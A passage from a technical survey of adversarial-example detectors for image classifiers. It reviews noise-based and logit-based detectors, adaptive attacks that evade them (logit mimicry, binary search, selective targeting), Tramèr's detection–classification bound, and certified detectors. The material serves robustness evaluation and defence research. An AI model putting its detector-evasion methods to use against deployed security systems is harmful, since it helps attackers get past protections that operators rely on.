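The first part, s₁, is high when noise helps class i catch up with or overtake the predicted class. The second, s₂, is the predicted class's lead without noise. Minimum-norm attacks stop near the decision boundary, where s₁ is high. Ordinary PGD goes far past the boundary and makes s₂ abnormally large. Running PGD over noisy copies of the input lowers s₁, but s₂ is still too large because the attack keeps increasing the wrong class's lead.

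The attacker does not have to choose either extreme. An adversarial image can be as far from the boundary as an ordinary clean image, with similar confidence and resistance to noise. The table illustrates this with invented logits, using a typical shift of 0.5 for clean images and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Attacked image | s₁ | s₂ | Shift | Standardised shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over the boundary | 2.2 | 0.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
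| Far over the boundary | −6.0 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| At an ordinary distance | −2.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | −0.4 |

With a threshold of 3, the test flags the first two images and accepts the third.

To produce such images, the attacker picks a clean image from another class and uses PGD to copy its logits:

minimise ‖Z(x′) − Z(x_t)‖₂²

where x_t is the clean image. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier, and the noise test caught only 17% of the results. A version of the test with ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attacker also averaged the objective over noisy copies, the test caught none.

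The classifier in this experiment was undefended. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* notes that copying another image's logits is hard on an adversarially trained network, so the same attack would probably fail on one. The paper does not show how well the noise test would work on such a network or whether a different attack would defeat the test.

### Retraining the detector

*Are Odds Really Odd?* had presented a very similar attack in 2019. The attacker computes the average logits of clean images in each class, both with and without noise, and searches for a perturbation that reproduces both averages for the target class. The experiments used one undefended CIFAR-10 network and a budget of 8/255. At one noise level and a 5% false positive rate, the noise test caught 99.9% of PGD attacks that used the Carlini-Wagner loss, but only 2.2% of these mimicry attacks.

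A defender could respond by training a new detector on the mimicry images. The study tested this with a small neural network that received an image's logits and its average logits under noise. The attacker then added the new detector's loss to the mimicry objective. A second version went through 25 rounds of new attacks and further training. The table shows the share of attacked images that each detector caught when it flagged 5% of clean images.

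| Detector | Mimicry attack | Attack that also targets the new detector |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on mimicry images | 62.7% | 1.7% |
| Retrained over 25 rounds | 83.1% | 2.9% |

Both detectors flagged a smaller share of attacked images than of clean ones. The study's conclusion that no detector can rely on the statistics of logits is too broad for an experiment with one undefended network and one small detector. Training on adaptive attacks can achieve more, since Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier, which was trained this way, rejects about 43% of such L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. But that verifier is a full-sized network that receives the image itself, so training can change how it responds to the image's features. A detector that receives only a fixed network's logits has to rely on those logits, which the attacker can manipulate.

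### Detectors whose designers had tried adaptive attacks

By 2020, designers usually tested their defences against adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examined thirteen published defences, nearly all of which had been tested this way, and circumvented every one. Only some of the defences were detectors, but two of these show how an adaptive attack can miss a weakness.

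The first detector combined two tests to cover both ends of the confidence range. It rejected an image if random noise changed the network's output too much, which catches images near a decision boundary. It also rejected an image if a gradient attack needed too many steps to change its label, which catches images far from any boundary. The designers tested the detector with an adaptive attack that added four losses without separate weights, so one loss could easily dominate the others.

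The successful attack used a binary search instead of combining losses. The attacker first ran 100 steps of PGD to make a confident adversarial example, then searched the straight line between it and the original for an image that passed both tests. If an image on this line resisted noise but was too far from the boundary, the attacker moved it back towards the original. If it was close enough to the boundary but too sensitive to noise, the attacker moved it the other way. If it failed both tests, the attacker started again with a new adversarial example. The attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the attacked images. An attacker can use the same kind of search to get past two confidence thresholds.

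The second detector, which held up better, had one adversarially trained network for each class. The system accepted a prediction only if the predicted class's network also recognised the image. The designers' adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to raise the score from any wrong class's network. The system checked only the network for the predicted class, so the attack could waste its perturbation budget raising the score of a different one. This perturbation waste came from the objective itself, not from a badly chosen λ.

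In the improved attack, the attacker chose one target class, fooled the classifier into predicting it, and then raised only that class's score. The attacker repeated this for every wrong class and kept the best result. At a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%. In another version of the system, where the class networks also made the prediction, it fell from 55% to 37%. More steps and restarts reduced accuracy by only about one further percentage point.

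The system therefore kept some real robustness, as expected of networks with adversarial training. But 37% is lower than adversarial training achieves by itself, so the detectors added nothing to that existing defence.

### Four more detectors in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues used their selective and orthogonal attacks on four detectors that no one had yet broken:

- The honeypot defence trains hidden patterns into the classifier that attacks tend to exploit, and flags images whose inner activity resembles the response to those patterns.
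- Dense layer analysis trains a second network to recognise unusual activity in the classifier's dense layers.
- The sensitivity inconsistency detector compares the classifier's output with that of a second classifier, which receives a transformed version of the image.
- The steganalysis detector, based on methods for finding hidden messages in pictures, examines the differences between neighbouring pixels.

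The honeypot defence had an AUROC of 0.994 against the single-step fast gradient sign method, even though that attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6%. All four detectors had AUROCs below 0.5 against the adaptive attacks, although the steganalysis detector was only just below.

The table gives SR@5 and SR@50, the shares of targeted attacks that reach the chosen class and escape detection when the detector flags 5% or 50% of clean images. Each figure comes from the better of the two attacks. The first column gives the highest attack success rate that each detector's designers had reported at a budget of 0.01.

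| Detector | Reported by designers | SR@5, budget 0.01 | SR@5, budget 0.031 | SR@50, budget 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Dense layer analysis | 13% | 83% | 100% | 87% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | 9% | 93% | 100% | 98% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 100% | 62% |

At the usual perturbation limit of about 8/255, every attack succeeded against a detector set to flag 5% of clean images. Most still succeeded when the detector flagged half of the clean images, so a stricter threshold would not have made any of these systems secure. The designers of the honeypot defence and of dense layer analysis confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detectors.

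The steganalysis result is weaker evidence about the published detector. Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector with a small neural network in place of its classifier, and tested only the simpler of its two sets of features. Their result shows that an attacker can imitate normal differences between neighbouring pixels, but not that the original system would have failed as badly.

Neither attack was always better. Against dense layer analysis at the smaller budget, the selective attack had an SR@5 of 83% and the orthogonal attack only 37%, so a tester who had tried only the orthogonal attack would have greatly overestimated the detector's robustness. Against the sensitivity inconsistency detector, the orthogonal attack did slightly better, at 93% compared with 91%.

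### The same detector under fixed and adaptive attacks

Kalita and Singh tested one recent detector against both kinds of attack and reported enough detail to compare them. Their detector makes six mild changes to an image: a rotation of 2°, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, weak random noise, a slight blur and JPEG compression. It then combines two quantities:

consistency = ½ S + ½ (1 − D)

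S is the share of the six changes that leave the predicted label the same, and D is the average absolute change in confidence. If five of the six changes preserve the label and the confidence changes by 0.1 on average, the consistency is ½ × 0.833 + ½ × 0.9, or about 0.87. The detector flags images with low consistency. It must run the network seven times per image, which took 8 to 15 times as long as a single prediction in one set of tests.

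Kalita and Singh also proved when such a score can add information to the network's ordinary output. If a change T flips the label, then

γ(x) ≤ √2 · ‖Z(T(x)) − Z(x)‖₂

where γ is the logit margin. For the label to flip, another class has to make up the whole margin. The predicted class's logit can fall and the other's can rise, and together these two movements cannot exceed √2 times the length of the total change in the logits. A flip therefore requires a small margin or a large movement of the logits.

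On clean images, the logits moved about as much for wrong predictions as for right ones with a similar margin, so consistency added little information beyond the margin. On 14 ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, consistency had an AUROC of 0.904 for finding mistakes on clean images, compared with 0.920 for confidence. But an attack can give a wrong prediction a large margin, so Kalita and Singh predicted before running the experiment that consistency would do better than confidence under attack.

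The fixed attack confirmed the prediction. The table gives AUROCs for separating clean images from images attacked with ten steps of PGD on the same 14 networks.

| Score | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
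| Movement of the inner representation | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The last score uses the same six changes but measures how far they move the activity in the network's last hidden layer. It did better than the consistency score at every budget, possibly because that activity can change noticeably while the label and confidence stay the same. The noise-only score did worse than chance at the two larger budgets. At 8/255, PGD pushed images so far past the decision boundary that weak noise affected their predictions less than those of clean images. Roth and colleagues detected PGD images reliably with noise, but they measured how the logits moved, not just changes in the label and confidence.

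For the adaptive attack, Kalita and Singh added a penalty for instability. The attacker maximises

CE(Z(x′), y) − λ · average over T of [ CE(Z(T(x′)), ŷ) + |c(T(x′)) − c(x′)| ]

where CE is cross-entropy, y is the true class, ŷ is the class currently predicted for x′, and c is the confidence. The first term moves the image away from its true class. The rest penalises the attacker if the six changes would alter the prediction or the confidence. JPEG compression has no useful gradient, so the attacker treats it as leaving the image unchanged when calculating the gradient.

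Kalita and Singh ran 20 steps of this attack on four of the networks. The last two columns show how well each score separates correct from incorrect predictions among the attacked images.

| Budget | λ | Attacks that succeeded | Detection AUROC, consistency | Error AUROC, consistency | Error AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
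| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.43 |

At 4/255, the detector's AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.09 when the attacker gave stability a weight of 5. Most attacked images were then more stable than clean ones, but only 6% of the attacks still changed the prediction. Consistency also ranked errors well at every weight, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87. Kalita and Singh conclude that, under this objective, an attacker can fool the network or keep the image stable, but rarely both.

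The AUROC of 0.09 is certainly a misleading measure of successful evasion, because 94% of the attacked images are failed attacks. The AUROC for the failed attacks alone must be between about 0.03 and 0.10, but the AUROC for the successful ones could be anything from 0 to 1. With a weight of 1, 70% of attacks succeeded, and the AUROC for those was between about 0.53 and 0.96.

The low success rate is also weak evidence for the detector, because the objective works against itself. At the start of the attack, the network still predicts the true class, so ŷ equals y. The stability penalty then rewards the attacker for keeping the true class secure under all six changes. If those changes barely affected the output, the whole objective would be approximately

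(1 − λ) · CE(Z(x′), y)

With a weight of 1, the two parts would nearly cancel. With a weight of 5, the attacker would start by strengthening the correct prediction. Much of the drop in success may therefore come from perturbation wasted in this way. A selective attack would change the label first and only then make the new label stable. Kalita and Singh did not test such an attack, and they acknowledge that a stronger attack might break the trade-off.

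Ranking errors well doesn't guarantee that a deployed detector will catch them, because the ranking compares successful attacks with failed ones, while the detector uses a threshold set on clean images. Suppose clean images have a consistency of 0.95, failed attacks 0.99 and successful attacks 0.97. Consistency then separates successful attacks from failed ones perfectly, but a threshold below 0.95 flags none of the attacks.

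### Attacks that aim for rejection

An attacker may want the detector to flag an image. This is easier than evading the detector, because the attacker only has to raise its score and doesn't have to make the network misclassify the image. In Chen and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, tiny perturbations made one confidence-calibrated network reject almost every image.

If people review the flagged images, an attacker can overload the reviewers. A system that handles 10,000 clean images a day with a false-positive rate of 5% sends them 500, and an attacker who submits 1,000 images designed to be flagged triples their work. *JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) concludes that anyone testing a confidence threshold should measure the extra review work that attacks create as well as the wrong answers that the threshold accepts.

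### Attackers with limited knowledge

Detectors are most useful against attackers who do not know one is in place. If such an attacker runs a standard attack from a software library, a detector suited to that attack would detect it at the high rates that designers report.

Keeping the trained detector secret helps much less if the attacker knows its design. Carlini and Wagner tested this by splitting the training data in half and training one detector on each half. The attacker could inspect one detector and had to evade the other. On handwritten digits, with a detector that used the classifier's inner layers, 84% of the adversarial examples made against one copy also evaded the other. Using higher-confidence examples raised this to 98%, with perturbations 28% larger. These attacks work because networks trained in the same way on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

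The dropout detector gave a similar result. On handwritten digits, 90% of the examples made against one network also fooled another, and a 15% larger perturbation raised the share to 98%. Against the detector that compared images with typical training images, the attacker needed only 5% of the training data, none of which the defender had used.

These attackers still had considerable advantages. When the detector was a separate network, they could inspect the classifier, and in most tests they had as much training data as the defender. An attacker who also had to build a substitute for the classifier would probably do worse. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* states that even the best attacks made on a substitute classifier typically succeed less than half the time.

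Defenders cannot count on attackers remaining ignorant of the detector. *Are Odds Really Odd?* cites Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. But a detector can still make preparation riskier for attackers who cannot inspect it, because they have to test their images on the live system. If each image independently has an 84% chance of escaping detection, the chance that ten images all escape is about 17%. If each has a 98% chance, that figure rises to about 82%, so the detector would probably raise no alarm.

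## Is detecting an attack easier than classifying the input correctly?

Detection is easier than correct classification, but only by a factor of two in the size of the perturbation if computing time doesn't matter. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands every attack of size ε can be turned into a classifier that withstands every attack of size ε/2. This gives a quick check on published detectors. If a detector's results imply a classifier far better than any known one, either its designers have made a breakthrough in classification or they tested it with attacks that were too weak.

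### Robust risk with detection

The theorem treats the classifier and detector as one system f, which returns either a class or a rejection, written ⊥. The system fails on an image x of class y if

f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε

where d is the distance between two images. The robust risk with detection is the share of images on which the system fails. One minus this risk is the robust accuracy with detection, the measure that Chen and colleagues used.

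A system that rejects everything has a risk of 100%, because it fails on every clean image. For an ordinary classifier, which can't reject anything, the risk is one minus the robust accuracy.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's classifier labels a possibly attacked image x̂ as follows:

1. It runs the system on x̂ and returns the class if the system accepts the image.
2. If the system rejects x̂, it searches within ε/2 of x̂ for any image x′ that the system accepts, and returns the class of x′.
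3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

Suppose the original system does not fail on x at distance ε, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. The search in step 2 always has something to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image x′, but the triangle inequality limits how far x′ is from x:

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

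The system never accepts a wrong class within ε of x, so the class of x′ must be y. The same argument applies to step 1. The new classifier is therefore correct under attack wherever the original system was robust. Its clean accuracy is at least as high as the original system's, because it keeps every answer that system gives on clean images.

For example, if ε = 8/255, an attacker with half that budget can change a red value from 120 to 124. The search then covers values from 120 to 128, all within 8 of the original.

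Wu and colleagues use a similar, practical method that searches for a nearby image the network classifies with high confidence. But the theorem guarantees a correct answer only where the detector is robust over the whole distance.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits either 000 or 111. If one or two bits flip, the receiver can detect the error because the result is neither message. If only one bit flips, the receiver can also recover the message by choosing whichever of 000 and 111 is closer. In general, a code that detects a given number of errors can correct half as many. A clean image corresponds to a valid message, and the perturbation corresponds to the errors.

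### Turning a classifier into a detector

The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that searches within ε/2 of the image it receives and rejects the image if the classifier gives any point there a different label.

Suppose the classifier gives the label y everywhere within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x. If the detector also accepts an attacked image x̂ at distance ε from x, every point within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ is within ε/2 of both, so x̂ must also have the label y. Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof relies on a midpoint, which exists for L2 and L∞ and not for every metric.

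Converting a classifier into a detector this way lowers its clean accuracy to the classifier's robust accuracy, because the detector rejects every clean image that has a differently labelled point nearby. The best network in Bunzel's comparison has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. If the robust figure is exact, a perfect search for such points would turn the network into a detector with 75.28% robust accuracy at 16/255, but its clean accuracy would also fall to 75.28%. Chen and colleagues' consistency check, which rejects an image if a short PGD attack changes its label, approximates this detector with a small search radius.

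### Testing published claims

Few papers report robust risk with detection, but it is easy to bound from more common figures. For the system to fail on an image, it must misclassify the clean version, wrongly reject it, or miss an attack on it. So

robust risk with detection ≤ false-positive rate + false-negative rate + clean error

where the false-negative rate is the share of attacks that the detector misses. The sum may count some images twice, so a paper's implied claim can be stronger than this bound suggests. The bound takes the paper's false-negative rate at face value, even if it comes from a fixed attack.

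For example, a CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had a clean error of 5%, missed at most 19% of attacks with an L2 budget of 4, and flagged at most 20% of clean images. These rates add up to a risk of at most 44%, which implies that a classifier exists with at least 56% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2. The best classifier Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 detectors. Six come from work described earlier: feature squeezing (Xu et al.), LID (Ma et al.), the Mahalanobis detector (Lee et al.), KD+BU (Feinman et al.), the noise test (Roth et al.), and a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel. The other eight are by Ma and Liu and by groups led by Grosse, Raghuram, Yin, Miller, Li, Jha and Yu. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the best comparable classifier in 2022, at half the detector's budget.

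| Dataset | Detector | Budget | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Grosse | L∞ 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | LID | L2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Raghuram | L2 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yin | L2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| CIFAR-10 | KD+BU | L2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Miller | L2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
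| CIFAR-10 | Raghuram | L2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ma and Liu | L∞ 4/255 | 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise test | L∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mahalanobis | L∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Li | L∞ 26/255 | 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | Feature squeezing | L2 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| ImageNet | Ma and Liu | L∞ 2/255 | 68% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Jha | L∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | Hendrycks and Gimpel | L∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
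| ImageNet | Yu | L∞ 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

The results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors imply a classifier more robust than the best one known at the time. Miller's detector, for instance, has a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9. By the theorem, it would yield a classifier with the same robust accuracy at a distance of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. None of the papers claimed such an advance in classification.

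Most of these papers tested only fixed attacks, and some adaptive tests were also too weak. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack on handwritten digits with a budget of 8.9. That is much larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

Passing this plausibility check is not evidence that a detector is robust. The robustness claimed for the noise test was modest enough to be plausible, but an adaptive attack later evaded the noise test completely.

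Tramèr could not test papers that reported only an AUROC, because the bound needs both error rates at the same threshold. With an AUROC of 0.90, the false-positive and false-negative rates at the best threshold could add up to anything from 10% to about 45%. If the clean error is 5%, the implied robust accuracy could be anywhere from 50% to 85%.

Classifiers have improved since 2022, but they still fall short of the robust accuracy implied by the large L∞ claims for CIFAR-10. No network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison exceeds 75.28% at 8/255, and none can do better at a larger budget. Yet the Mahalanobis detector's claim implies 81% at 10/255, and Li's implies 80% at 13/255. Ma and Liu's claim implies 96% at 2/255, which is more than the best network achieves without any attack.

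On a defended network, the bound can greatly overstate the risk, because the classifier may still be right when the detector misses an attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) gives an exact formula for a given set of attacked images:

system's accuracy = classifier's accuracy + share of images both misclassified and flagged

Here a flagged image counts as a success. If the classifier is right on 50% of the attacked images and the detector flags 40%, the system's accuracy can range from 50%, if the detector flags only images that the classifier gets right, to 90%, if it flags only mistakes. The detection rate alone therefore doesn't show how much the detector adds. This accuracy also leaves out clean images, so a system that rejects everything would score 100%.

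### What the theorem leaves open

The new classifier is far too slow to use, because searching a ball for an accepted image is a hard optimisation problem. If unlimited computation made robust classification easy, the classifier's robustness would not be surprising. Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled out this possibility, but argues that the main obstacle seems to be a shortage of training data, since adversarially trained networks are much more robust on their training images than on new ones. The construction needs no more data than the original detector, and it uses the extra computation only after training, to classify images.

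Researchers have proved that, for certain artificial tasks, any robust classifier must sacrifice clean accuracy or use more training data. The theorem extends these results to detectors at twice the distance. Tramèr's text gives half the distance in one such case, but the theorem implies twice. Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to find do not extend to detectors, because the theorem does not cover computing time.

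The theorem also requires a true metric, which must satisfy the triangle inequality. The size of an adversarial patch, a visible sticker on part of an image, is usually measured as the number of adjacent pixels it covers. This measure violates the triangle inequality because two patches in different corners do not combine into one larger patch.

Robust risk counts every bad input that exists, whether or not an attacker could find it. A detector that is not robust in this sense can still be useful against attackers who do not know about it or who lack a secret key. The theorem applies to claims of protection against every attack within a perturbation budget.

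### Detectors with guarantees

A certified defence comes with a proof that its robust accuracy is at least a stated value, so no future attack can reduce it below that value. Tramèr compared two certified defences for CIFAR-10, a detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues and a classifier by Huan Zhang and colleagues. The detector had 37% robust accuracy with detection at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and the classifier had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255. At twice these budgets, the detector had 32% and the classifier had 33%.

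The close match is consistent with the factor of two, but it rests on only two pairs of results. The theorem is also a weaker check here, because a defender with unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by examining every point in the ball. A slow certified classifier would therefore not be surprising. The detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues has the practical advantage of being fast. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) derives similar bounds for networks with several extra classes for attacked images.

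Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, base a detector on the network's Lipschitz constant L. If the input moves by a distance r, the logits move by at most L · r. Let q be the logit margin. For any attack that changes the label,

q(x) + q(x̂) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

The attack has to erase the original class's lead, q(x), and then build a new lead, q(x̂). The factor √2 arises for the same reason as in Kalita and Singh's inequality.

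Since q(x) cannot be negative, a successful attack within ε has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the limit is 0.71. A system that rejects every image with a margin of 0.71 or less therefore catches every successful attack within ε = 0.5, including adaptive ones. The earliest detectors also used a simple margin threshold, but without this guarantee.

The factor of two appears here as well. Suppose the system halves the threshold to about 0.35. If it accepts a clean image, the clean margin is above 0.35, so the margin after a successful attack must be below 0.35 and the system rejects the attacked image. The system can accept a successful attack only on an image whose clean version it rejects, and robust risk with detection already counts that image as a failure.

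The guarantee requires a known value of L, which few networks have. Zhang and colleagues tested it on SortNet, a network designed to have L = 1. The detector rejected 10.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at an L2 budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1.0. (Their discussion gives 35–41% at 0.5, but their results table assigns those rates to two approximate versions without the full guarantee.)

They also report that an existing rule, which rejects an image if its certified radius is below ε, rejected 86% of clean images at ε = 0.5. But the certified radius is q / (√2 · L), so the two rules are the same inequality and should reject the same images on the same network. The reported improvement must therefore come from something other than the theorem.

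### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues estimate L separately for each image. The detector runs a ten-step attack on the image z that it receives, within a distance of ε, and stops at a point z′ if the label changes. It then computes

L′ = [ q(z) − q(z′) ] / (√2 · ε)

and rejects the image if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2 · L′ · ε. Here q(z′) is the lead at z′ of the class originally predicted for z, so it is negative once the label has changed.

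Substituting L′ into the rule gives q(z) + q(z′) ≤ q(z) − q(z′), which simplifies to q(z′) ≤ 0. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out, and the detector rejects an image exactly when the short attack removes the predicted class's lead. This is Tramèr's search for a differently labelled neighbour, with a radius of ε instead of ε/2. Detection rates are high because the clean original is within ε of any successful attack and has a different label, so a perfect search would always find a change of label.

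The detector has a high false-positive rate because, on an undefended network, most clean images also have a close neighbour that the network labels differently. On a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10, the detector caught every attack made with the basic iterative method, but it rejected 29.5% of clean images at an L2 budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at the usual budget of 0.5. A budget of 0.1, spread evenly over an image, changes each value by less than half the step between adjacent pixel values.

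Zhang and colleagues describe 63–83% of the attacks on this network as both rejected and formally certified. The certificate holds if L′ is at least as large as a value computed from the attacked image and its clean original. Only a tester has the original, so a deployed system can't tell which rejections are certified. Meeting the condition proves that the detector rejects that particular attacked image, which the tester already knows from running the detector, but it doesn't guarantee anything about attacks that nobody has tried.

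Against an adaptive attack that maximised the wrong class's margin, the detector still caught every attack on CIFAR-10, but the certified share fell to 3–24%. Running several searches per image raised that share to at least 96.5%. On ImageNet, the detector missed 12.6% of these attacks at a budget of 0.1. A stronger attacker would look for adversarial images from which the search's ten gradient steps fail to reach another label.

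When Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained the VGG16 network against L2 attacks of size 0.5, the detector's false-positive rate at that budget fell from 92.7% to 29.8%, and the detector caught 98.4% of PGD attacks. A second version of the detector, which also uses a nearby point with a high margin, had its false-positive rate fall from 93.6% to 32.2%. The improvement makes sense because robust training leaves fewer clean images with a differently labelled neighbour.

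A system that rejects 29.8% of clean images can have at most 70.2% robust accuracy with detection. One of the classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had 66% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.85 without rejecting any inputs. A stronger network than VGG16 might make the detector more competitive.

### A claimed proof that attacks must be detectable

In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) claim a more general guarantee. Their detector compares the network's inner representation of an image with a second representation, in which each pixel value is rounded to a nearby prime number, up or down according to a secret bit. With two decimal places, a value of 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41.

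The detector finds the image's nearest neighbours among clean images in each representation. It then uses the Gromov–Wasserstein (GW) distance to measure how differently the two groups of neighbours are arranged, by comparing the distances within one group with those within the other. An attack should move the image more in the network's representation than in the rounded one, which should change the GW distance.

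The central theorem states that, with high probability,

| GW²(attacked) − GW²(clean) | ≥ τ, where τ = max(τ₁, τ₂, 0)

τ₁ and τ₂ each subtract an upper bound on one of the two quantities from a lower bound on the other. If the ranges overlap, both are negative and τ is zero. The theorem then reduces to the claim that an absolute difference is at least zero, which is always true.

Kaul and colleagues argue that τ grows with the size of the attack, but their assumptions do not imply this. They assume a limit on how far an attack can move the network's representation, and no minimum. Their lower bound also depends on a gap between near and far neighbours, and the size of the gap that they can guarantee shrinks as the attack grows:

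gap after attack ≥ clean gap − 2 · (largest possible shift + 1)

where the 1 accounts for the changed label. With a clean gap of 3, the guaranteed gap is 0.8 for a shift of 0.1, 0.4 for a shift of 0.3, and zero for any shift of 0.5 or more.

A more basic problem is that the supporting theorems on attacked images assume that the attack leaves the nearest neighbours unchanged in both representations. The GW distance depends only on those neighbours, so it doesn't change either, and the difference that the theorems are supposed to guarantee is exactly zero.

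The detector may still work for reasons that the theorem doesn't cover. It correctly classified more than 95% of images as clean or attacked for 12 of the 13 fixed attacks, and 85.7% for the other, Gaussian blur. Against adaptive attackers who knew the design but not the secret bits, its accuracy was 84–90%. Keeping the bits secret is a legitimate defence, but these results don't show how well the detector would work against an attacker who knew them.

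## How can a tester tell a strong detector from a weak attack?

A tester can't distinguish the two by AUROC alone, because a detector scores well both when no adversarial example can get past it and when such examples exist but the attack misses them. The tester needs separate evidence that the attack finds these examples when they exist. Tramèr's theorem can help the tester spot an implausible claim, but only experiments can show whether a particular attack was strong enough.

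Surviving the standard attacks is weak evidence that a detector is strong. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* points out that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail, however powerful it is. The problem persists. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) describe robustness evaluations as often inconsistent and unreliable, with many relying on mismatched models and unverified code.

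### Attacking confidence directly

If the detector uses confidence, the attacker should look for the most confident mistake. Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot (2019) call attacks of this kind MaxConfidence attacks. For an image x of class y, the attacker wants

m(x) = max over j ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of p_j(x + δ)

As in Chen and colleagues' attack, this takes one search for each wrong class.

Suppose the system accepts an image when its confidence is at least a threshold τ, with τ above 0.5. Then the budget allows an attacked image that is both misclassified and accepted exactly when m(x) ≥ τ. The same attacked image is therefore the best choice at every such threshold, so the tester needs to run the attack only once.

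A success–failure curve plots two rates at each confidence threshold. The success rate is the share of clean images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and the failure rate is the share of attacked images that it accepts and misclassifies. Suppose a network classifies four clean images correctly with confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, and the most confident mistake near each has a confidence of 0.97, 0.60, 0.92 and 0.55, respectively.

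| Threshold τ | Success rate on clean images | Failure rate under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.94 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.98 | 25% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.65 to 0.80 only loses a correct answer. Unlike a ROC curve, this curve covers the classifier as well as the detector, so the tester doesn't have to decide whether to leave out failed attacks or misclassified clean images. With no threshold, the two rates are the clean accuracy and the robust error.

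The attack is optimal only if each search finds the true maximum. For a linear model with a softmax output, it can. The quantity to maximise is

log p_j = −log Σₖ exp(z_k − z_j)

When the logits are linear in the input, the right-hand side is a concave function, so gradient steps can't get stuck at a local maximum that isn't the global one. This isn't guaranteed for a deep network, where a MaxConfidence attack may still miss the most confident mistake. The attack also stops being optimal if the detector uses something other than confidence, because the most confident mistake may not be the one the detector is least likely to flag.

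### Keeping the worst result for each image

Different attacks, and different random starts of the same attack, often succeed on different images. If two attacks each get past a detector on 30 of 100 images, an attacker who can use both succeeds on 30 to 60. Averaging the two results always gives 30. A tester can correct for this by counting an image as a failure if any run of any attack produced a mistake that the detector accepted.

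Stutz and colleagues attacked two SVHN networks 84 times, counting each restart separately, with an L∞ budget of 0.03, and calculated the robust error after rejection.

| Network | All runs pooled | Best single run | Second best | Fifth best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.0% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 51.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated training | 39.1% | 23.6% | 13.7% | 12.5% |

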